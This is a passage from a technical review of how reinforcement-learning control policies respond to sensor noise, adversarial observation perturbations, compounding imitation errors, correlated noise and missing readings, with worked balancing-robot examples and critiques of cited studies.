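The penalty lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks, though only the point mass became stable. Young (2026) says in *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* that the method offers a tunable trade-off between performance and predictability. The cheetah's lower return fits this description, but the higher returns on swing-up and running do not.

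The improvements under noise don't match the changes in λ₁. Standing had the largest drop in exponent, but its return under noise barely changed. Swing-up improved under noise even though its exponent rose. For walking, the drop from 0.1614 to 0.1405 means a 10⁻⁴ error takes only eight or nine more steps to grow to size 1, which seems too little to explain a clear improvement over 1,000 steps. The penalty may have helped by making the policy react less sharply to its readings, but the experiment did not measure this. With three seeds per task, chance could also account for some of the mismatch.

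Standing was more predictable with the regularized policy. At a noise level of 0.5, its paths stayed closer together than the original policy's, although the returns were similar.

### Following a good example

The second remedy leaves the original training alone and changes the policy afterwards. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, short for "global stabilisation via intrinsic fine tuning", start with a policy that already performs well. They run it from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each and keep the run with the highest return as a reference. Then they continue training with a new reward that ignores the original task. At each step, the method finds the point on the reference run closest to the current observation and takes the point after it as the target. The reward is

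1 / (κ²·D² + 1)

where D is the distance between the next observation and the target, and κ² is 17/3. Landing exactly on the target earns 1, and landing a distance of 1 away earns 0.15. Since the distance covers every observed variable, the policy now has a reason to correct the ones that the task reward left free.

With SAC, the exponent for Humanoid Walk fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, while the return rose slightly, from 920 to 940. Before fine-tuning, an error of 10⁻⁴ would reach size 1 in about 48 steps, but afterwards it would grow to only about 0.003 over a whole episode. Across the six walker and humanoid tasks, SAC's exponents fell by factors of 8 to 56, and five of them ended below 0.01, the threshold at which Wang and colleagues' result allows a fractal return.

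All six exponents remained slightly positive. An exponent of zero may be close to the lowest practical value for a walking robot whose policy does not correct its position along the floor. GIFT also does not constrain the timing of the gait, because the target depends on the nearest point of the reference run, not on elapsed time.

PPO benefited much less than SAC. Its exponent fell by a factor of about three at best, and for Walker Walk it rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526, a change well within the uncertainty. The paper describes a roughly tenfold improvement for both algorithms, but its figures support this only for SAC. PPO had barely learned the humanoid tasks, with returns of 84, 28 and 12 out of 1,000 before fine-tuning and even lower returns afterwards, but its exponents on those tasks were low from the start, at about 0.01. A low exponent therefore doesn't show that a policy is good, because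 a robot that has fallen and stays down is also predictable.

Young and Pugeault also note that a robot that starts far from the reference run may not converge to it, and that the reference may pass through states that are hard to control. They tested GIFT with small changes to the starting state but did not report returns under observation noise, so how much it helps with noisy sensors is still unknown.

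### From chaos to fragility

Young and Pugeault's 2024 paper treats chaos as evidence that a policy is fragile under sensor noise. The link is plausible but weaker than the paper suggests.

Two walkers with the same gait can be half a stride apart, so that one has its left leg forward when the other has its right leg forward. The deviation between them is large, yet they cover the same distance and earn the same return. If the gait is a limit cycle, a closed loop of states to which nearby paths return, a shift in phase (the position along the loop) persists without growing. In a chaotic gait, the timing can wander, and a tiny initial difference may eventually put the walkers completely out of step. This lowers the return only if the wandering leads to stumbles or slower walking.

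Not all trained policies are chaotic. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied policies with memory in mazes and in Procgen, a set of procedurally generated video games. The trained policies settled into limit cycles and returned to them after a disturbance. Their Lyapunov exponents over 1,000 steps were mostly negative, whereas those of untrained random networks were positive. These tasks restart repeatedly from the same conditions, which helps bring the paths back together, so the result may not apply to a robot that walks without interruption.

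Even when individual paths are unpredictable, their statistics can be stable. Two runs of the logistic map from nearly identical starting points soon diverge, but over a long time both spend the same share of their steps in each part of the range. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, use this idea to study distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the probability distribution of returns instead of only the average. They prove that the return distribution changes at most in proportion to the change in the starting state if nearby states lead to similar distributions of next states. They measure similarity by how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

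This assumption fails in a deterministic chaotic system with perfect observations. Rudd-Jones and colleagues expect the randomness of practical tasks to restore it, but not all randomness will. Zero-mean noise added to the next state leaves the average next states as far apart as before, and the distance between the distributions can't be smaller than the distance between their averages. To restore the assumption, the noise has to act before the dynamics stretch and fold the state, as noise in the actions does.

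In one study, a distributional version of DQN had a smoother training signal than ordinary DQN. The distributional version's returns were only slightly or inconsistently better on two chaotic maps that the policy could stabilize, and more clearly better for swimmers in two chaotic flows that the policy could not stabilize. PPO learned about five times faster than both and had the best returns on three of the four tasks. The study shows that a policy can earn good returns even when its paths are chaotic, but it is about learning in chaotic environments rather than resistance to sensor errors.

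A perturbed state also differs from a noisy observation. Lyapunov exponents measure how an existing deviation in the true state grows or shrinks. They don't measure how much each reading error disturbs that state through the policy's actions. The balancing robot at k = 2.0 has a negative exponent, but noise keeps its deviation large because the policy responds too strongly to its readings.

The exponent also describes only very small deviations. At the walker's growth rate, a deviation of 0.1 would reach size 1 in about 14 steps, and each step adds new reading errors. With noise that large, the robot's deviations are too large for λ₁ to describe during most of the episode. Its return then depends on how well the policy performs in the states the robot reaches, and on how often the robot falls.

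## Why a sequence of decisions can cost more than one prediction

When an image classifier mislabels a photograph, the mistake doesn't change which photograph comes next. A policy's mistake can do more harm, because the rest of the episode starts from the state that the mistake leads to.

Suppose a robot earns one point per decision for 1,000 decisions, and noise causes a wrong action once in 1,000 decisions on average. If the robot recovers at once, each wrong action loses one point, so the expected loss is one point. If a wrong action makes it fall and it can't get up, the expected loss is 368 points. For a small error rate ε, the loss over T decisions is about εT with immediate recovery and about εT²/2 without recovery.

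Most of the theory on this question gives upper bounds on the loss. How fast these bounds grow with the horizon depends mainly on the assumptions about recovery from errors.

### An opponent that alters the readings

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) to study worst-case noise. An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added set B(s) for each state s, which contains the readings an opponent may show the policy when the true state is s. For a position sensor accurate to 10 cm, B(s) would be every position within 10 cm of s. The opponent picks a reading ν(s) from this set, the policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), and the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

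For a fixed policy, the worst-case return V(s) satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The term γV(s′) makes this different from an attack on a classifier. A false reading that doesn't lower the immediate reward may still reduce the total reward the most, if it leads to a state where later errors do more damage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the correct value, so in a small task one can calculate exactly how badly a given policy can do.

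Finding a good policy is harder when an opponent can alter the state readings, as in a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). One example has three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a point in state S1, action 1 earns a point in S2 and S3, and the other choices earn nothing. With correct readings, the best policy earns a point at every step, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99. If the opponent shows S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3, the same policy chooses wrongly every time and earns zero. A policy that picks either action with equal probability earns 50 on average, whatever the opponent does. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but this can fail in an SA-MDP.

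There may also be no policy that is best in every state. For example, suppose a task stays forever in its starting state, A or B. Going left earns a point per step in A and nothing in B, and going right does the reverse. The opponent can show either reading in either state, so it can make the two look identical, and no policy can be perfect in both. The designer therefore has to decide how much each starting state matters, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

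Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the opponent can take away. It depends on D, the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false reading can cause. They measure this change by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. The limit is

loss ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R| · D

The square in the denominator arises for the same reason as the T² in the falling robot example. A wrong action can occur at any of about 1/(1−γ) steps within the horizon, and each wrong action can lower the reward at about 1/(1−γ) later steps.

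At γ = 0.99, the theorem multiplies D by 19,802·max|R|. Returns lie between −100·max|R| and 100·max|R|, so no loss can exceed 200·max|R|, and the theorem is informative only if D is below about 1%. For a policy that adds Gaussian randomness to a single motor command, as PPO does in training, D stays that low only if false readings shift the average command by no more than about 2.5% of the Gaussian's standard deviation. For a policy without randomness, D is 1 if any permitted reading changes any action even slightly, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

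On some tasks, though, the theorem's limit is only about twice the true loss. Suppose a robot earns a point per step while it stands, never falls with correct readings, and falls for good with probability D at each step when the readings are false. With D = 0.1%, it loses 9.1 of its 100 points, and the theorem's limit is 19.8. For even smaller D, the true loss is about 10,000·D, half the limit. A theorem of this form that covers every task can therefore improve on this one by at most a factor of about two. A much tighter limit has to assume that the robot can recover.

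### When nearby states have similar prospects

One such assumption is that a small change in the true state changes the best achievable result only slightly. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) use it in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* to analyse certainty-equivalent policies, which treat an estimate of the state as exact and choose the action that would be best if it were. In the simplest case, the estimate is the latest reading, so the policy behaves like one that has learned its task perfectly without noise.

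A short argument shows why such a policy loses little. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. (Bozkurt and colleagues count costs to minimize instead of rewards.) Suppose that moving the state by a distance r, with the action held fixed, changes Q by at most K·r. The true state is s, the reading is y, and they are at most r apart. Write a(y) for the action that is best at y and a(s) for the one that is best at s. Then

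Q(s, a(y)) ≤ Q(y, a(y)) + Kr ≤ Q(y, a(s)) + Kr ≤ Q(s, a(s)) + 2Kr

Misreading the state therefore reduces the return by at most 2Kr per decision. This bound does not depend on the policy's Lipschitz constant M, so it also holds for policies that switch abruptly between buttons. A perfect policy switches only where both buttons are about equally good.

For a task of T steps, Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the policy's expected cost exceeds that of the best possible policy for noisy readings by at most 2rG, where

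G = q + Σ [(1 + L)·v(τ+1) + q], summed over τ = 1, …, T−1

Here q is the Lipschitz constant of the cost of one step, L is that of the dynamics when the action is held fixed, and v(τ+1) is that of the best achievable cost from step τ+1 to the end. Halving the noise halves the limit. The effect of the horizon depends on v. A standard recursion gives v(τ) ≤ q + L·v(τ+1), and with q = 1 and T = 100 this leads to very different results:

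| Dynamics constant L | Limit on v at step 2 | G | Limit on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,810 | 3,620r |
| 1.0 | 99 | 10,000 | 20,000r |
| 1.1 | about 125,000 | 2.9 million | 5.8 million r |

When L is below 1, G grows in proportion to T, so the average extra cost per step stays bounded. G grows as T² when L = 1 and exponentially in T when L is above 1.

The recursion is pessimistic because it compares two states under the same actions, although a good policy would act differently in each. The balancing robot has L = 1.1. If the cost is the size of its lean and corrections add no cost, the best policy with perfect readings is k = 1.1, which brings the robot upright in one step. Only the present lean then adds to the cost, so v is 1 at every step. Using this value gives G = 308 and a limit of 616r over 100 steps. The true worst case is about 109r, because the lean never exceeds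 1.1r.

The constant v stays moderate when a good policy can recover from nearby states with little loss of reward, even if the system is unstable without control. It grows without bound when recovery is impossible. For example, two positions a centimetre apart at the edge of a cliff can have completely different futures, and no finite v describes the difference.

Two things limit what this implies for trained policies. First, the policy has to be optimal at every reading the noise can produce, including readings that training never covered, where a neural network may do badly. Second, Bozkurt and colleagues point out that a certainty-equivalent policy, which treats its estimate as exact, would never choose a sensing action that carries a reward penalty, so in the tiger puzzle it would open a door without listening.

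Smoothness also removes a factor of the horizon when the controller has the wrong model of its sensors. In *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025) study controllers that track a belief, meaning a probability for each possible true state. They bound the loss of a policy designed for an inaccurate model by a multiple of that model's error in predicting the next belief. If the best achievable cost under the true model changes smoothly with the belief, the multiple is 2γ/(1−γ)² times that cost's Lipschitz constant, or 19,800 times the constant at γ = 0.99. If the best achievable cost under the inaccurate model is smooth too, the multiple is γ/(1−γ), or 99, times the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. When the constants are equal, the second bound is a hundred times lower.

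### Errors in copying an expert

Much of the theory of accumulating errors comes from imitation learning. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) pointed out that the usual theory of prediction does not apply to imitation learning, because the learned policy influences its own future inputs.

Suppose that in an episode of T steps, the learned policy has probability ε at each step of choosing a different action from the expert on the states the expert visits, and that it can lose at most one extra point per step. The chance that the first wrong action comes at step t is at most ε. After that action, the policy may reach states that no demonstration covered, so assume it loses a point at every step from t onward. Summing over t gives an expected extra loss of at most ε·T(T+1)/2. The usual bound, T²ε, also allows for errors that cluster at the start of the episode.

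DAgger addresses the assumption about unfamiliar states by having the expert also label the states that the learned policy reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

With DAgger, the error rate ε describes the states that the policy itself reaches, so the policy makes εT mistakes on average over T decisions. If a mistake would leave an expert who took over afterwards at most u points worse off, the total loss is at most uTε. For a car that drifts slightly within its lane, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T. For a robot on a cliff path, u can be as large as T because not even an expert can undo a fall, so the limit is quadratic again even though DAgger has solved the problem of unfamiliar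 states.

With discrete actions, ordinary imitation can avoid any extra penalty for a long horizon without collecting more data from the expert. Foster, Block and Misra showed this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) for training that maximizes the probability of the expert's recorded actions. The loss in return is at most proportional to the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, multiplied by the range of possible returns. If one network makes all the decisions, this chance depends on the number of demonstrations and on how many different policies the network could represent. It need not rise with the length of the episode, because longer demonstrations also contain more examples.

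This reasoning requires the policy to match the expert exactly, which it cannot do when actions are continuous. A network may output 0.4999 where the expert chose 0.5. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, gives a case in which n examples reduce the typical error to about 1/n, but the chance of an exact match stays at zero.

Their main theorem gives a rate for the exponential growth of such errors in stable systems. For smooth, deterministic policies, there are tasks in which the loss is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error on the expert's states, up to a cap.

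The proof uses two possible worlds that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has two state variables, and the action adds directly to them. With one choice of the constants, an uncontrolled step multiplies the state by a matrix with rows (1.2, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.6) in one world, and (−0.95, 0.3) and (0, 0.6) in the other. Both worlds settle without control. In both, the expert reacts to the second variable by cancelling the 0.3 in the top row. Near the resting point, the first variable stays at zero in the demonstrations, so they don't show how the expert would react to it.

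A policy that copies the visible reaction also cancels the 0.3 coupling that kept the first world stable. From then on, each step multiplies the first variable by 1.2 + h in one world and by −0.95 + h in the other, where h is the policy's reaction to that variable. These factors differ by 2.15, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. With the best compromise, h = −0.125, deviations grow by 7.5% per step in both worlds. The expert, who knows which world it is in, uses h = −1.2 or h = 0.95 accordingly and removes the deviation in one step.

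Taking no action would have been stable in both worlds but would not have copied the expert. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations of a system built on this idea, random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy. During training by ordinary imitation, the closed-loop error rose while the error on held-out demonstrations fell.

If the environment is unstable without control and the state has enough dimensions, the error can double at every step, whatever method the learner uses.

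### Better demonstrations and fewer readings

The two worlds are indistinguishable only because the demonstrations never leave a narrow path. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss from ordinary imitation grows only in proportion to T if the expert's states are spread out enough in all directions and the expert's closed loop is stable.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, whose stability condition appeared in an earlier section, produce such data on purpose. They add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. In the two-world example, the noise would push the first variable away from zero, and the data would show how the expert corrects it. The noise spreads the state most in the directions where errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most examples. With equal parts clean and noisy demonstrations, the limit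 on the loss again grows in proportion to T.

On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, this method did about as well as DAgger without using data from the learned policy. However, recording the noisy actions as the correct ones led to very poor performance when the noise was large.

The other remedy they analyse is action chunking, a form of the open-loop execution described earlier, in which the robot carries out several actions per reading. If the environment is stable by itself, deviations shrink during each chunk, and a badly learned reaction cannot amplify them. Above a minimum chunk length, which can be fairly short, the limit on the loss does not grow with T. On a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, carrying out longer chunks improved success. Predicting more actions without carrying them out had much less effect.

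Chunking requires a stable environment. It badly hurt performance on HalfCheetah, which needs constant feedback. The balancing robot would have the same trouble, since ten steps without correction multiply its lean by 2.6. With chunking, the policy also takes in fewer reading errors, but each one influences a whole chunk of actions.

### From copying errors to reading errors

These exponential results do not directly apply to reinforcement learning. A policy that made its robot unstable would earn low returns during training, so training would change it. The learner could also tell which of the two worlds is real by trying out actions. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof depends on a learner that cannot try out actions. The proof does cover offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings.

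Copying errors and reading errors also affect the closed loop differently. In the balancing robot, a policy that copies the expert's k wrongly changes the factor c = 1.1 − k, which can turn a shrinking deviation into a growing one. A reading error ε adds −kε to the next state but doesn't change c, so noise can't make a stable linear loop unstable. It can destabilize some nonlinear loops, as in Sontag's example.

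A disturbed action, however, causes the same loss whether the disturbance comes from poor copying or a bad sensor. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learned policy's own closed loop is contracting, with the constants C and ρ defined earlier, the loss is at most C(2 + M)/(1 − ρ) times the total action error on the expert's states. For the balancing robot with k = 0.3, this multiplier is 11.5 however long the task runs. Reading errors of at most δ cause only a bounded deviation in such a loop, so if the cost function changes smoothly with state and action, the total loss from noise grows in proportion to Tδ, with no quadratic or exponential term.

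The T²ε argument is relevant again when noise appears only after training and leads the policy into unfamiliar states. Training with noise lets the policy learn in such states, much as DAgger does for imitation learning, but a fall remains irreversible.

### Decisive moments

An average error rate doesn't show how much each mistake affects the outcome. For any policy, the expected loss compared with perfect play is the expected sum, over the steps of the episode, of how much worse each chosen action is than the best one in that state, assuming perfect play afterwards. This difference is close to zero for many decisions, but a few can determine the whole outcome. As an example of a decisive mistake, Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe a car that misjudges its position and turns left into a wall, when the same turn would have been correct a few metres further on.

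Suppose an episode has 1,000 decisions, and a wrong action loses 50 points at ten decisive steps and nothing at the others. If noise causes wrong actions at a random 1% of steps, an average of 0.1 decisive steps are affected, for an expected loss of 5 points. An opponent who can also disturb 1% of the steps, but chooses which ones, can cause wrong actions at all ten decisive steps, for a loss of 500 points. An open-loop test that counted wrong actions would measure a 1% error rate in both cases.

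In 2017, researchers demonstrated this effect on policies trained to play video games. An opponent that timed its disturbances well could do serious damage by disturbing only a small share of the steps. The SA-MDP allows for such timing, because its opponent can leave readings unchanged when altering them would do no harm, but it does not limit how many readings the opponent may alter.

Ordinary sensors make large errors by chance, not at the moments when they would do the most harm. Bozkurt and colleagues extend their limit to a sensor that is usually within r of the truth but, with probability at most p, can be off by up to a larger distance r′. The noise size r in the limit then becomes (1−p)r + pr′. If a position reading is usually within 1 cm but is off by up to a metre 1% of the time, the effective noise size is 1.99 cm, so these rare errors only about double the limit.

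However, the probability of a glitch has to stay below p in every situation, not just on average. A camera that fails 1% of the time may fail mainly when it faces a low sun, and the car may face the sun at the same junction every evening. The camera's failures can then do damage at a decisive moment, even without an opponent to time them.

### When the sequence is safer

Feedback can also make a policy less sensitive to noise than a single prediction. Unlike a classifier, which labels an input once, a robot that makes 50 decisions a second gets a new reading every 20 milliseconds and can usually correct an error before much has gone wrong. With the best setting for independent random errors, the standard deviation of the balancing robot's true lean is 0.46σ, less than half that of the error in a reading.

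That result relies on errors partly cancelling, which worst-case errors don't do. If every reading is within r of the truth but an opponent picks the error, the best setting for random noise, k = 0.19, allows a lean of up to 2.1r. Among policies of this form, k = 1.1 gives the smallest worst-case lean, 1.1r. With the random errors of an ordinary sensor, though, k = 1.1 more than doubles the typical lean compared with k = 0.19. Designing a policy for one kind of error can therefore make it perform worse under the other.

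Many wrong actions also do no harm. In Pong, while the ball is moving away from the player's paddle, almost any movement is harmless as long as the paddle gets back in time. A classifier has no such periods, because every wrong label counts as an error.

Repeated decisions can greatly reduce failures. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle that it should pass on the right, and its camera identifies the correct side 85% of the time. If the car makes a single decision and sticks to it, it fails 15% of the time. If it makes 20 decisions, each moving it slightly to one side, it succeeds if more moves are correct than wrong. With independent errors, it then fails only about once in 4,000 approaches.

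But if a crooked camera or a misleading shadow causes the error, all 20 readings may be wrong in the same way. The car then steers toward the wrong side 20 times, and its failure rate returns to 15%.

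## Constant offsets, slowly varying noise and missing readings

A constant error in the readings, like the crooked camera's, also harms the balancing robot. The robot's lean follows x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t), so the effect is easy to calculate.

### Persistent offsets

Suppose the sensor always reads δ too high, so that the policy's correction is u = −k·(x + δ). The lean stops changing when x = (1.1 − k)·x − k·δ, which puts the resting point at

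x = −k·δ/(k − 0.1)

At k = 0.3, a constant offset δ makes the robot settle at a lean of −1.5δ, whereas independent errors of standard deviation σ produce a typical lean of only 0.5σ. The lean exceeds the offset because a leaning robot keeps tipping. At −1.5δ the sensor reads −0.5δ, and the policy responds with a push of 0.15δ, which cancels the 10% that the lean would otherwise gain at each step.

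| Response k | Displacement after 100 steps, offset δ | Standard deviation after 100 steps, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 130δ, growing | 20.5σ, growing |
| 0.1 | 10δ, growing | 1.0σ, growing |
| 0.19 | 2.1δ | 0.46σ |
| 0.3 | 1.5δ | 0.50σ |
| 1.1 | 1.1δ | 1.1σ |
| 2.0 | 1.05δ | 4.6σ |

In the marginal case, k = 0.1, the displacement grows as 0.1·δ·T over T steps, because the errors all shift it in the same direction. Similarly, if a walking robot's speed reading is 1 cm per second too low and the policy keeps that reading exactly at the target speed, the robot is 60 cm too far forward after a minute.

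The best k for independent errors is 0.19, but the displacement caused by an offset shrinks as k rises to the stability limit of 2.1. It never falls below δ.

A policy with memory can sometimes work out the offset. If the robot stands still without a push from its motors while its tilt sensor reads one degree, the reading must be wrong, since a robot leaning by one degree would start to fall. This reasoning fails if a steady wind could be holding the robot up. It also fails for an offset in the robot's measured position on a uniform floor, because the robot moves the same way wherever it is.

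*Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar, 2023) compared the effects of persistent and independent errors on a trained policy. A simulated robot pushed a box across a table and succeeded if the box came to rest within 0.75 cm and 9.7 degrees of its target. The policy had memory and trained with small errors of both kinds. The test used errors up to 4.5 times larger, with 1,000 episodes for each combination.

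Without noise, the policy succeeded in 99.1% of episodes and took 4.9 seconds on average. With the largest per-step errors (standard deviations of 0.45 cm and 0.09 radians), it still succeeded in 99.0% and took 5.4 seconds. When errors of the same size stayed fixed for the whole episode, success fell to 84.5% and the average time rose to 9.1 seconds.

The offsets are large enough to explain this drop. If the policy had moved the box until the readings matched the target, offsets this large would have left the box outside the tolerance in about 29% of episodes. The policy failed in only 15.5%, perhaps because it could keep trying until the box reached the target or time ran out. Adding per-step noise to the largest offset raised success to as much as 91.3%. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues suggest that the more varied observations sometimes trigger useful behaviour. The extra noise may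 also have made the box stop in slightly different places, some of them within the tolerance.

### Slowly varying noise

A common model of drifting errors is autoregressive noise, in which each error keeps a fraction α of the previous one and adds a new random part w:

ε(t+1) = α·ε(t) + w(t)

With α = 0 the errors are independent, and with α close to 1 an error lasts for many steps. If the overall standard deviation of ε stays at σ, the variance of the balancing robot's lean settles at

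V = k²σ²/(1 − c²) · (1 + αc)/(1 − αc), where c = 1.1 − k

The first factor is the variance under independent errors, and the second is the effect of correlation. At k = 0.3, raising α from 0 to 0.9 increases the standard deviation from 0.50σ to 1.24σ. As α approaches 1, the standard deviation approaches 1.5σ, the value for a persistent offset.

Correlation can also reduce the spread. At k = 2.0, the same change in α lowers the standard deviation from 4.6σ to 1.5σ, because a policy that overcorrects amplifies fast-changing errors more than slow-changing ones. With α = 0.9, the best k is about 1.05, more than five times the best value for independent errors.

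Correlated noise also makes a single observation less adequate. Suppose every episode starts with the robot exactly upright, and the first reading is 1 degree. With k = 0.3, the policy's response moves the robot to −0.3 degrees. At α = 0.9 the next error is probably near 0.9 degrees, so the sensor reads about 0.6. A policy that receives only this reading pushes the robot further in the same direction, although it is already leaning that way. If the policy also remembered the start, it could subtract the expected error of 0.9 and recover the true lean of −0.3.

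The true state and the current error together determine the probabilities of what happens next, but the policy receives only their sum. Memory also helps with independent errors, because it lets the policy average several readings, but averaging works poorly on correlated errors. At α = 0.9, about 19 readings of a fixed quantity carry as much information as one reading with an independent error.

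In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) trained policies under autoregressive noise in six simulated tasks, using PPO, SAC and A2C (an older algorithm related to PPO). At α = 0.9, SAC's return fell from a baseline of 8,920 to −42 on HalfCheetah, and from 4,244 to 318 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. The loss was statistically significant in 13 of the 16 combinations of task and algorithm, with ten training runs for each condition.

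These figures do not isolate the effect of correlation, because the total noise also grew with α. The random part w had a standard deviation of 1 at every α, so at α = 0.9 the total noise had a standard deviation of 2.3 and more than five times the variance of w. Mysore acknowledges that part of the loss may come from this extra noise.

The baseline is also a problem, because the paper describes α = 0 both as independent noise and as the clean condition. At α = 0, PPO scored the maximum of 500 on CartPole, a task that ends when the pole tilts by about 0.2 radians. Random errors of about one radian would have made this score almost impossible, so the baseline probably had no noise. A better test would vary α while holding the total variance fixed, as in the formula for V.

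The earlier *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2025) did include independent noise. Large independent errors during training lowered returns on CartPole but produced little extra dependence on older observations, as measured by a statistical test. Autoregressive noise lowered returns and created strong dependence. The size of an error and its pattern over time can therefore cause different kinds of damage, although the more strongly correlated noise was again larger in total.

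### How often readings must arrive

When a reading is missing, the controller can still estimate the state from earlier readings and its own actions. In an unstable system this works only for a while, because any error in the estimate grows.

Take a system that multiplies its state by a at each step, with small random disturbances. Without a new reading, the variance of the estimation error grows by a factor of about a² per step. If readings arrive independently with probability p, the chance of missing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and by then the variance has grown by about a²ⁿ. The average over all possible gaps stays finite only if (1 − p)·a² is below 1, which means

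p > 1 − 1/a²

Sinopoli, Poolla and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, proved that such a threshold exists for the Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating the state of a linear system from noisy readings. The threshold is 0.17 for the balancing robot, with a = 1.1, and would be 0.75 if the lean doubled at each step. The threshold also limits control, because no controller can keep the robot upright more accurately than it can estimate the lean.

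Systems with many state variables can have more complicated thresholds, because regular sampling may repeatedly miss the same part of the state. Park and Sahai show in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* that slightly irregular sampling times remove this complication. The critical probability of losing a reading is again 1/a², where a is the growth factor of the fastest-growing direction.

An arrival probability above the threshold keeps the average squared error finite but doesn't prevent long gaps between readings. If readings for the balancing robot arrive with probability 0.2 at each step, about one in 265 is followed by a gap of at least 25 steps, which is long enough for an estimation error to grow elevenfold.

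Networks and sensors also tend to fail in bursts. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012) analyses losses on a connection that alternates between a good and a bad state. In the simplest case, an outage continues at each step with probability q, and the argument above requires q·a² to be below 1. For the balancing robot, the average outage must therefore be shorter than about 5.8 steps. A sensor that works 99% of the time would break this condition if its outages lasted ten steps on average.

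### Filling a gap

A policy still has to output an action when no reading arrives. Suppose the balancing robot is leaning by one degree with k = 0.3 when its sensor, which has been accurate so far, stops working. The designer could insert a zero, repeat the last reading, or predict the lean from the known dynamics and past actions. The lean in degrees would then be:

| Steps without a reading | Insert zero | Repeat last reading | Predict |
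|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.61 | −0.22 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.59 | −2.19 | 0.11 |

Zero is also a valid reading, so if it replaces a missing one, this policy treats the robot as upright and does nothing while the robot tips further. Repeating the last reading works well for about five steps, after which the policy corrects a lean that is no longer there. Predicting the missing readings works throughout the outage if the model is right, but an error of 0.1 degrees in the last reading would still grow to 0.26 degrees in ten steps. Continuing a sequence of actions planned before the outage gives the same result as prediction if the plan used the same model and nothing else disturbs the robot.

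Experiments with randomly missing observations go back at least to 2015, when Hausknecht and Stone trained policies with memory on Atari games with a flickering screen. Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, tested a similar idea on simulated robot arms, replacing each missing observation with zeros. A network with memory summarized past observations for the policy. The success rates below compare its best-performing version on the first two tasks with a policy that had no memory:

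| Task | Memory, all readings | Memory, half the readings | No memory, all readings | No memory, half the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 95% | 9% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| Press a handle | 82% | 7% | 39.3% | 1.0% |
| Close a drawer | 54% | 62% | 63.5% | 37.3% |

Only the drawer task supports the paper's headline result that MEMBOT keeps up to 80% of its peak performance with half the readings. On the other two tasks, memory helped at every dropout rate, but MEMBOT still lost nearly all its success at the highest rate.

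Performance fell sharply even when few readings were missing. With 80% of readings available, the version with memory succeeded on the plate task only 45% of the time. At that rate, four out of five gaps last a single step, so the zeros used in place of missing readings may have done more harm than the lost information. The experiment did not test this by repeating the last reading instead.

Zhuang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control*, instead tested a policy that plans actions in advance, trained by imitation learning. It plans nearly a whole episode from the first observation, then revises the remaining actions as new observations arrive. When an observation is missing, the robot continues with the current plan. On ten difficult simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 52.5% of the time with missing observations and 56.3% with every observation.

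Two other policies, which planned only a few actions ahead, held the robot still until the next observation. They succeeded about 20% of the time, less than half their normal rate. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar input. The policies had trained on recordings of moving robots, and a stationary robot produced observations with little sign of motion. Even a plan made from the first observation and never revised did better, at 34.0%. The policies also differed in other ways, so continuing a plan may not explain the whole gap between 52.5% and 20%.

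A robot that continues a plan also relies on its surroundings staying still. In five tasks with moving targets or obstacles, the robot succeeded 4% to 10% of the time when it never revised its plans and 43.6% of the time when it revised them regularly.

### Losing a sensor for a whole episode

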